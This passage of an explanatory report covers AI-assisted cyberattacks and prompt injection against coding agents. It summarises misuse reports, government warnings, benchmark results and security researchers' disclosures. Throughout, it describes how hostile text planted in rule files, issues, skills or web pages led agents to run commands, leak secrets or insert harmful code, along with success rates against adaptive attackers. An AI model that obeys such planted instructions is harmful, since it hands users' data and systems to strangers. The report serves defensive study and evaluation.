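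Outsiders also can't check the link to China. Klein mentioned similarities to earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited Chinese intelligence. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that Anthropic couldn't disclose. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built something in private, and suggested that the attackers might have wanted to be seen. This is speculation, and a group might equally have picked Claude Code because it worked well.

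Some news reports were imprecise about how many intrusions succeeded. CyberScoop wrote at the start of its article that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number it targeted. heise online wrote that the attack was ultimately prevented, although Anthropic had confirmed several successful intrusions.

### What a company can see

Anthropic had the attackers' requests and the model's replies, so it could tell which tasks they gave the model, when the attackers were active and what the model got wrong. An investigator at one of the victims would see strange activity on the network but might not know that a model was behind it, let alone which one. Anthropic's reports are therefore good evidence that this kind of misuse happened, and reasonable evidence of how the attackers divided the work.

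Anthropic's published cases can't show how common it is for attackers to use coding agents. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that the company chose the most notable and novel ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a year of Anthropic's investigations more broadly, but its 832 cases are only a subset of the accounts the company banned, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. The study includes only cases in which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so brief or clumsy attempts are probably missing.

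Anthropic also sees only its own service. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* argues that more sophisticated attackers may use other companies' models or open ones to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. That seems right, but the data may overstate what the average attacker does, because Anthropic publishes its most striking cases. The company wrote in both 2025 reports that the behaviour it saw likely reflected patterns across all leading models, but data from a single company can't establish this.

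None of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, except for a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output. This finding is especially hard to interpret because the safeguards on those models may have worked, attackers may have found cheaper models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

Anthropic also cannot observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. In its 2026 report, the company tries to estimate how much AI helped, which it calls uplift, from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. For the extortion campaign, the right comparison would be with what the same criminal could have done in the same month using ordinary hacking tools. Nobody ran that experiment, so the comparison depends on judgment.

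Some reporting has improved since the dispute. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, notes that the September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for its cases. One case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign whose planning, preparation and live attacks involved more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and embassies. As in 2025, people mostly chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material in several of the operations, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026).

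### British and American warnings in late 2026

Government agencies learn about AI-assisted attacks through incidents that organisations report to them. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had affected organisations in several sectors. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, some caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

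The NCSC was mostly describing specialised programs it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which work much like coding agents. Developers originally made them for authorised security testing, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weak points. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. This weakens one of the remedies Anthropic used in 2025, banning accounts, because a company can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded.

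According to the NCSC, these attackers were faster, more thorough and more persistent than people working without coding agents, and their costs were lower. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agents gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Their activity was noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future agents might be stealthier. It said established security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

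An attack doesn't have to be novel for its cost to matter. Suppose an attack has a chance p of succeeding, brings the attacker a value v if it does, and costs c. It is worth trying when

pv > c

As a made-up example, if the online shop's customer records are worth $500 to a thief and an attack has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the expected gain is $50. That is less than the cost of a skilled person's afternoon but more than the $5 it costs to run an agent. Cheaper attacks can expose many small organisations whose main protection was that nobody had bothered to attack them. The NCSC makes the related point that attackers can now find forgotten keys in minutes, when those keys might once have gone unnoticed for years.

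Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The later statement could still be true, since attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the new flaws, but Martin's report is a reason not to treat "a marked rise" as a measured growth rate.

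The FBI followed on 5 December with its own public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It said that since at least October, attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns around the world against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, and it described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The warning uses "Super Intelligence" where other agencies write "AI". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a Trump administration executive order requires the term, so it doesn't imply that the attackers have unusually powerful models.

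Skinner notes that the FBI did not name the agencies or groups involved or announce any arrests. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations that involved automated AI tools. Neither agency's statement shows what share of all attacks involves AI. Agencies also have to infer AI involvement from traces such as unusual speed, so they may miss careful attackers and mistake some conventional automation for AI.

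The FBI published indicators of compromise, including about a hundred internet addresses. It told organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because attackers often rent addresses that later pass to harmless users. Anthropic shared its indicators only privately in November 2025. Such lists are most useful soon after an attack, so publishing them later would help less.

Much of the FBI's advice would also limit accidents with a company's own agents. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. These would limit what an attacker could do with stolen credentials, and also what an agent like the one at PocketOS could do. The FBI also wants systems to revoke compromised credentials automatically, because an attack can move faster than a security team can respond.

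Defenders use the same abilities to search logs and find faults in code. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the November case, and Horne said AI was helping developers find and fix flaws faster than ever. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, still expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose attempt fails can try another target, but a defender's agent that makes a mistake may shut down the system it is supposed to protect.

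## Tests of resistance to hidden instructions

A coding agent can obey instructions that a stranger left in a file, even at a company with good security. Researchers measure how often this happens by attacking agents in simulated workplaces, where the agents can't do real damage. In results published during 2026, the share of attacks that worked ranges from zero to more than 90 percent, sometimes for the same model, so a score means little without a description of the test.

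### How a test works

To test resistance to prompt injection, a researcher gives an agent an ordinary task, plants instructions for a harmful action where the agent will come across them, and then checks whether the action happened.

For the online shop, a tester might copy the project into a container, add a made-up database password and put hostile text in the bug report about the discount. The agent gets the usual request to fix the failing test. When it stops, a small program checks whether the password leaked. The tester also checks whether the discount now works, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack.

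The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* is a small test of whether coding agents resist hidden instructions. It has 35 samples with planted instructions and 10 harmless samples that show whether an agent raises false alarms. No model raised any in the results updated in April 2026. Each sample runs in a container that holds decoy secrets and has no network connection, so even a successful attack can't send anything out.

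Testers usually report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts in which the harmful action happened / all attempts

A lower attack success rate is better for the user. The rate depends on what testers count, and some count a partly completed attack as a success. Some also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which can be far higher than the share of all attempts that succeeded.

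### Two early tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 74 tools for the agents, 97 user tasks and 27 goals for an attacker. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting produces 629 security cases.

An ordinary program checks whether each attack worked, for example by looking for a transfer from the bank account to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because hostile text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

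AgentDojo's developers tested ten models. The attacker's goal was met in 47.69 percent of cases with GPT-4o and 33.86 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.95 percent with Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ scored low because it was less capable, not because it was especially secure. It completed only about a quarter of the user tasks when nobody was attacking, and a model that can't do a task such as booking a hotel for its user usually can't do it for an attacker. More capable models therefore tended to look easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can distinguish resistance from inability by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to see whether it can complete the task at all.

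Attack success rates against GPT-4o also varied widely around the average. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92 percent of the time, probably because the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read there. Attacks with one goal in the travel setting never succeeded, because they required two unrelated harmful actions and the agent often did only one.

The most effective defence tested on GPT-4o cut the attack success rate to 7.5 percent by having the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text. For example, an agent that had chosen only a tool for reading email couldn't send any. But in 17 percent of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. This is usually true for a coding agent, because the shell it needs to run a test can also delete files.

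AgentDojo's agents had no shell. A year later, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents that could run shell commands, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers put hostile text in rule files, which tell an agent how to write code for a project. Programmers often download these files from strangers. Their 314 attacks covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In each run, the agent had three minutes to restructure a small published project according to its rule file, while the researchers' software recorded every command.

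When Cursor selected the model automatically, between 66.9 and 84.1 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. In a comparison of editors and models on one project, the lowest rate was 41.1 percent, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1 percent of attacks succeeded in Cursor and 52.2 percent in Copilot, so the software around a model can considerably affect how often attacks succeed.

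These rates are high partly because the researchers turned on automatic approval for all commands, so there were no permission prompts. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample of 339 results they checked by hand, 89.6 percent of the successes had been carried out in full, which would lower the top rate from 84.1 percent to roughly 75 percent. Some attacks asked only for information about the computer, such as a list of environment variables, and collecting it does no harm unless someone sends it out.

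Permission prompts for commands wouldn't have removed the problem. In another 314 runs, the hostile text contained instructions to put the harmful commands into the project's own code, which the programmer could run later. The resulting code contained the commands in 88.2 percent of these runs.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which now has more than 900 combinations of task and attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes testing 13 models from six providers on it. But older tests no longer distinguish well between the most resistant models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that Claude models had "saturated most public benchmarks", and it stopped reporting one on which their scores had been perfect or nearly perfect for several releases.

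### Scores in 2026

Anthropic replaced that test with a newer one that the security company Gray Swan developed with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model makers. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to attack leading models, then collects the attacks that work on many of them. The scenarios include coding, using tools and controlling a screen, and a successful attack causes serious harm such as stolen data or an unintended payment.

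Gray Swan reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table gives results from the July system card and from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Version of the test | Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
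| July, 28 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September, 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| September, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September, 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

In September the most resistant model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 percent within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 percent. These rates are much lower than the single-attempt rates from 2024 and 2025, but the attacks and tasks were different, so the decline doesn't show how quickly resistance has improved.

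Even results from the two versions of Gray Swan's test aren't directly comparable. The rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It was also run with a feature of Anthropic's service that passes some requests related to cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

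Two independent benchmarks found much higher attack success rates for coding agents. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents with tampered skills. Its 155 cases included altered helper files as well as hidden instructions, and each case had its own program to check for evidence of the unsafe action. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 15.5 percent. The rate was 41.8 percent for Codex with GPT-5.5, 48.4 percent for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, and 50.3 percent for Codex with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model.

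Jin and colleagues also ran the same models in different harnesses. GLM-5.1 scored 33.5 percent in Claude Code, much better than in Codex. But MiniMax-M2.7, another Chinese model, scored about 34 percent in both, so neither harness was safer with every model.

In the other benchmark, Singh, Yang and Chen put malicious requests in the issues that programmers ask agents to resolve. In 4,176 runs on Cursor, Claude Code and the Codex desktop app, 66.5 percent of these requests got through, according to *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026).

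Much of the gap between these results and Gray Swan's probably comes from where the hostile text was placed. An agent has little reason to follow instructions on a web page it reads, but good reason to follow those in an issue the user asked it to resolve or a skill the user installed. A model trained to ignore instructions from third parties may therefore still follow them when they appear in such an issue or skill.

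### The Trajectory Labs trial

In July 2026, the outside company Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code and Codex in a trial commissioned by Anthropic. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and tried each one ten times, making 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

Without added safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in 19.03 percent of attempts, or about 137 of 720. The three latest Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, averaged 0.09 percent. If that average weights all 2,160 attempts on the three models equally, about two attacks succeeded. Adding automatic checks lowered the rates in both products.

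Anthropic published the results in August and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The design still gave OpenAI's model some advantages. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest level of reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at "high". Anthropic also had no access to the scenarios, so it couldn't have trained its models on them.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models with reported results. It is hard to say which models this favoured. Attacks tailored to one model tend to work best on that model, so these might work better on its successors than on a rival. But Anthropic may have trained the successors to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. Attacks tailored to GPT-5.6 Sol or to the newer Claude models would probably succeed against them more often than these did.

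The trial also left out the companies' own browser protections. Both agents controlled the browser through the same simple MCP tools from Trajectory Labs instead of the browser extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI provide. This made the comparison between models fairer but less like ordinary use. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved the browser, so the rate for someone who uses Codex only in a terminal may well be below 19 percent.

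Both products ran in their least restricted modes. Codex therefore ran without its sandbox, which limits network access. That limit might have stopped some thefts by shell command, but not those through the MCP browser tools.

The trial is therefore better evidence about the models than about the complete products. A product can also have flaws that such a trial wouldn't reveal, like the faulty command check that Tracebit found in Gemini CLI. The trial supports the conclusion that the Claude models of July 2026 resisted this set of attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then.

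### Ten runs of one scenario

A rate based on 720 attempts is less precise than that number suggests, because ten runs of one scenario share the same task and hostile text and so are not independent tests. The result will probably repeat from run to run, whether the text fools the model or is too clumsy to work. The repeats show how consistently the model behaves in that scenario, but not how it would handle a different attack.

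GPT-5.6 Sol's 137 failures could have come from as few as 14 scenarios, with the attack working nearly every time in each, or from all 72, with the attack working about twice in ten runs. The overall failure rate would be the same. In the first case, the model would have a serious weakness to a few kinds of attack, which its maker might find and fix. In the second, almost any attack would work occasionally.

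Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For the rate of 19.03 percent, this gives:

| Value of ρ | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% range for the rate |
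|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 16 to 22% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 12 to 26% |
| 1 | 72 | 10 to 28% |

The true value of ρ depends on the results for each scenario. But even the widest range is far above the Claude models' rate, so the difference between the companies is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Opus 5 system card shows how far real results can be from independence. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56 percent of them succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, the share of scenarios with at least one success would have been

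1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 0.67

or about 27 of the 40. The attacker actually succeeded in 13. The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, and 200 attempts weren't enough to break the others.

A test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when the agent controlled a screen. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, nearly 100 percent would have succeeded by then. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts against the same model worked.

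AgentDojo's 629 cases have a similar limitation. They reuse 27 attacker goals and mostly the same wording for the hostile text, so they amount to fewer than 629 separate tests.

### A small rate and many documents

An attack success rate of 0.09 percent means about one success in 1,100 attempts. Suppose an agent with that rate reads 1,000 hostile documents, and each has an independent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

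1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000 ≈ 0.59

or about 59 percent. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 19.03 percent, only ten hostile documents would give a chance of about 88 percent.

The 59 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on about two successful attacks. Even if all 2,160 attempts had been independent, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 0.01 to 0.33 percent. Over 1,000 hostile documents, the chance of at least one successful attack would then be between roughly 11 and 96 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts included repeated runs, which are not fully independent.

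This calculation, too, assumes that the attempts are independent. If an attacker sends the same text to 1,000 people who use the same agent, the attempts are closely related, so the text may fool the agent for many of them or for none. Attempts that use a thousand different texts from different attackers are closer to independent.

Most people's agents will never read 1,000 hostile documents, because nearly all the files and web pages they read are harmless. If one document in 100,000 were hostile, an agent would have to read about 100 million documents to encounter 1,000 hostile ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real share, which depends on the agent's work. A programmer whose agent reads mostly in-house code runs less risk than a company whose agent sorts bug reports from the public.

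An attacker cares about the total number of agents that read the text. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, where the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim in advance. A model maker also has to consider the total, because with millions of users, an attack success rate that is negligible for each of them can still produce regular thefts.

The tests also measure only how often attacks succeed, not how much damage a successful attack would do, which depends on what the agent can access.

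### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance, but an attacker whose attempt fails can change the wording, the position of the text or the action it asks for, and try again. A model may have learned to resist the attacks on the list and still be vulnerable to a new variation.

The wording of a hidden instruction can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. On GPT-4o, AgentDojo's main attack succeeded about 48 percent of the time, while three other phrasings of the same goals succeeded less than 6 percent of the time. Choosing the best of the four phrasings for each case raised the success rate ten percentage points above that of the main attack. Testing only the three weaker phrasings would have made the model seem fairly safe. Debenedetti and colleagues considered a fixed set of attacks unsatisfactory for this reason, so they designed AgentDojo to let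 other researchers add new ones.

Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity in Cursor. When they tried 20 of their attacks with several versions of the surrounding text, 19 succeeded with one version and none with another.

The September system card contains the clearest evidence. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the earlier version. The table shows the share of successful attempts with extended thinking on and no added safeguards:

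| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Scenarios the stronger attacker broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

The models and scenarios stayed the same, but the rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3 percent to over 90 percent. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one, so a fixed test can mislead even someone who only wants to choose between models.

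These figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic's service passes some requests to an older model. In the stronger test, the older model answered about 64 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks came from those answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the service doesn't pick at random which requests to pass on, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. Sonnet 5 offers the clearest comparison because Anthropic reported that none of its requests were passed to the older model, and its rate still rose about 65-fold.

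Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios that it used for the test and gave it 200 attempts at each, so these high rates don't predict how often real attacks on users will succeed. Anthropic calls these conditions a "highly permissive threat model", since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's setup, and they risk discovery with each attempt.

The objection is fair but applies less to a popular coding agent than to a company's private system, because anyone can install Claude Code or Codex and practise attacks on their own computer without the eventual victim noticing. Attackers still have to guess what the victim will ask the agent to do and what the agent will read. The risk from a determined attacker therefore probably lies between the results of the fixed tests and those of the stronger attacker, which is a very wide range.

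In July, The Decoder reported Anthropic's view that Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The July results mostly involved attacks developed on other models. Two months later, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in every coding scenario, though without the added safeguards that Anthropic's claim depended on.

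A fixed test still helps detect when a model has become worse, because a model that fails against known attacks is unlikely to resist new ones. A good score is weaker evidence of resistance, and it becomes less informative as attackers learn which attacks the test contains and write others.

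## Why the risks were discussed so soon after release

Prompt injection, the weakness these tests measure, was publicly known before anyone could use a coding agent from a major developer. Anthropic warned about it on 22 October 2024, the same day it offered developers computer use and, with it, a shell tool. Outside researchers demonstrated attacks within three days.

### A warning on release day

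The warning appears in Anthropic's post *Developing a computer use model*. The company's safety staff worried that Claude, which works from screenshots, would come across hostile instructions on web pages.

Anthropic released computer use anyway. It thought the feature might worsen the catastrophic risks of some future model, so it wanted to start on the safety problems while its models were still fairly weak. That reasoning suits catastrophic risks, which grow with a model's abilities. It applies less to the risks ordinary users face, because even a weak model with a shell can send a user's passwords to a stranger.

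Willison (2024) quoted more of Anthropic's advice the next day. The company had trained both new models on examples of prompt injection, but it still advised developers to isolate them and keep a person involved. Much of the official advice from 2026 also recommends these two precautions.

Others repeated the warning more bluntly. In The Register, Thomas Claburn quoted Anthropic's admission that Claude might follow commands on a web page over those of its user, and introduced it with "it gets even better". On 24 October, Jason Martin (2024) wrote about the problem for the security company HiddenLayer in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*. A day later, Golan (2024) called the feature "a ticking time bomb" in *Claude Computer Use*, a post for the security company Prompt Security.

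Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had a working attack by 25 October. His post *ZombAIs* describes how a web page could lead Claude to give an attacker remote control of the computer. Rehberger noted that computer use was in beta, but traced the attack to "a fundamental design problem" in applications built on language models. In a post of the same name, Willison (2024) called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work" and thought it should not surprise anyone who had been paying attention.

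### The Month of AI Bugs

Security came up just as quickly after the 2025 launches. DevClass wrote about Claude Code's option to skip its prompts, on launch day Willison searched Codex CLI's code for its sandbox, and Tracebit reported its attack on Gemini CLI two days after Google released it.

When Tracebit published that attack a month later, reporters had a video demonstration they could describe step by step, as CyberScoop did. CyberScoop added the flaw to a "growing list" of cases in which agents had acted more like malicious hackers than helpful assistants, and mentioned the tampered Amazon Q extension as another. Comparing the agents to hackers is a little misleading, because a person wrote the hostile instructions in both cases.

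CyberScoop also quoted Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal and had been warning that agents need too much access to people's separate apps and data. iTnews' *Google's Gemini CLI agent could run malicious code silently* reported that someone found a serious flaw in the tool one month after its release, but it actually took two days.

Rehberger then published about one flaw a day in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) announced more than 20 posts, on products including Claude Code, the cloud version of Codex, Amazon Q Developer, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's agent Jules. Every coding agent Rehberger reviewed had flaws, and some of the attacks could take over a programmer's computer without the programmer's consent. Rehberger had reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing them.

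Many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, a few within days. Others ignored the reports for months or stopped replying, and some flaws were still unfixed when the series began. According to the series' website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), it published such cases partly to hold unresponsive vendors accountable. Rehberger was also alarmed that vendors who seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection kept adding riskier features.

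By the middle of the month the series had covered ten products. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called it "a fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how common these flaws still were, almost three years after people started discussing them. Rehberger's later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), counts over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker steal data without any action by the user, and others let an attacker run any code or leave lasting instructions in an agent's memory. The count is good evidence that the weakness was widespread, but it doesn't cover victims, so it gives little indication of how often criminals used the weakness.

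Officials were working on the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, had run its own experiments and reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that many agents were vulnerable to hijacking. In Britain, a technical director at the NCSC who signs as David C published an essay on prompt injection on 8 December 2025 and thanked Rehberger for discussing it. The acknowledgement documents a link between Rehberger and official advice, but it doesn't show that his August series prompted the essay.

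In July 2026, incidents involving OpenAI's internal agents widened the debate from the safety of users' computers to developers' control over their own agents. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) argued that model builders should be legally liable for the consequences.

### Explanations for the early attention

The best-supported explanation is that people already knew about prompt injection. Willison had named the problem in 2022, OpenAI had warned developers about it in 2023, and Anthropic warned them again on the day it released computer use. Rehberger first thought of a month of AI bugs when ChatGPT got plugins, more than two years before he carried it out. The people who attacked computer use within three days of its release had little time to study it, so they must have relied mostly on what they already knew.

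Critics' own statements suggest that the tone became so urgent because of what agents could do and access. Rehberger called computer use dangerous because it let a model run commands on a machine autonomously, and Whittaker objected to how much access agents need. A chatbot that obeys a stranger may give a bad answer, but an agent with the user's permissions can hand over the user's files. Prior knowledge of prompt injection doesn't explain the urgency, since such attacks had affected chatbots for two years.

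The demonstrations were also easy to follow, as Willison's remark about Rehberger's first attack and CyberScoop's retelling of the video show. That simplicity may have led to the coverage, but the evidence for that is weaker, because reporters also cover flaws that take pages to explain.

Open source code made inspection quicker in some cases, but it wasn't necessary. Willison could look for Codex CLI's sandbox on launch day only because OpenAI had published the code. But Rehberger also found flaws in Cursor and Devin, which are closed commercial products, and the first attacks on computer use needed only a web page for the model to read.

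The first criticism came too early for fast adoption to explain it. In October 2024, the attacks came within days of a beta release for developers, before many people could have depended on it. Adoption explains the later official interest much better. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) linked the February 2026 programme to the growing use of agents in businesses and government.

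Security firms had something to gain from discussing the risks. HiddenLayer and Prompt Security both sell protection for AI systems, and Golan's warning appeared on a site that advertises the company's products. This commercial interest is only indirect evidence of why someone wrote a particular post. Independent researchers benefit too. Rehberger gave conference talks on the August findings, and many vendors pay for reports of flaws, according to the series' website, but Rehberger also described giving up many evenings and weekends to the work. The wish for attention may explain the speed of the warnings and some of the headlines, but it doesn't affect whether the flaws were real, and vendors often confirmed that they were by fixing them.

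### The objection that little had changed

Long before they had agents, programmers ran strangers' code from packages and downloaded projects. Anyone who had accepted that risk for years could reasonably ask why agents should cause so much more alarm.

Official bodies partly agree. The NCSC wrote in a May 2026 text, reprinted by New Business, that many of the risks of agents "are not new", and listed access control, secure development and the supply chain among them. GitSpawn and the flaw in Gemini CLI's trusted settings were conventional and could have been exploited without a model. Many of the flaws Rehberger found were fixed before most users heard of them, as was the one Tracebit found.

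A demonstration also proves less than an attack on real users. The researcher chooses the project, the request and the timing, and also acts as the careless user. A real attacker has to get the hostile text to someone with a vulnerable agent, and that person then has to give the approvals the attack needs. Tracebit's attack has no known victims. This argument was stronger in July 2025 than in August, when the altered Nx packages used the victims' own agents to search for secrets.

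*Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that organisations might either hold back from agents out of excessive caution or adopt them unchecked until a serious breach forced a correction. In SC Magazine UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head* (2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that well-trained coding tools could make software safer, because the software people already write is "consistently vulnerable".

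The critics' best reply is that an agent may treat text it reads as instructions. Ordinary software carries out steps that somebody wrote in advance, as *Agent Security RFI* puts it, while an agent interprets what it reads and chooses its own actions. Installing a package is one decision about one piece of code, but an agent that fixes a bug may read the bug report, its comments, the README, an error message, a package's release notes and several web pages. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* treats all of these as possible sources of instructions. Most of them were harmless when only people read them, because a programmer would not follow an instruction in an error message to post a password.

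People also pay less attention. OWASP notes that many developers give their agents full permissions and approve their actions automatically, and surveys of Claude Code users support this.

In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, released on 12 January 2026, NIST says that agents share some flaws with other software, such as faulty login checks. It then asks about the distinct risks that arise when a model's output controls a program: hostile data that misleads the model, models that somebody has tampered with, and models that do harm with no attacker involved. The sceptics are right about many individual flaws, but fixing those flaws leaves the distinct risks in place. The early critics wrote mostly about hostile data that misleads the model.

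### Official advice on using agents

The fullest official account of that risk is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C of the NCSC argues that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous. Security specialists who hear it tend to expect a complete fix like the one for databases, but there may never be one for language models.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead, an old term for a program with special rights that somebody with fewer rights tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. He says they should assume that an attack could let someone do anything the model's tools allow. For a coding agent with an unrestricted shell, that means everything the user's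 account can do.

The essay recommends ordinary software limits over filters for suspicious phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. It also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's rights. If R stands for a set of permitted actions, an agent that has read text from n sources may then do only

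R(agent) = R(user) ∩ R(source 1) ∩ … ∩ R(source n)

which means only what the user and every source are all allowed to do. David C finds the rule attractively simple. For the online shop it would be very strict. A stranger who reports the faulty discount has no right to edit the shop's code, so an agent that had read the report couldn't edit it either.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Fowler's site, recommends the less drastic approach of splitting work so that each part blocks at least one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The shop's agent could read the report and repair the code without network access, and the programmer could download the time-zone package separately. This would prevent data theft during the repair, but the report could still lead the agent to write harmful code. That is one reason the article also recommends small steps that people can review.

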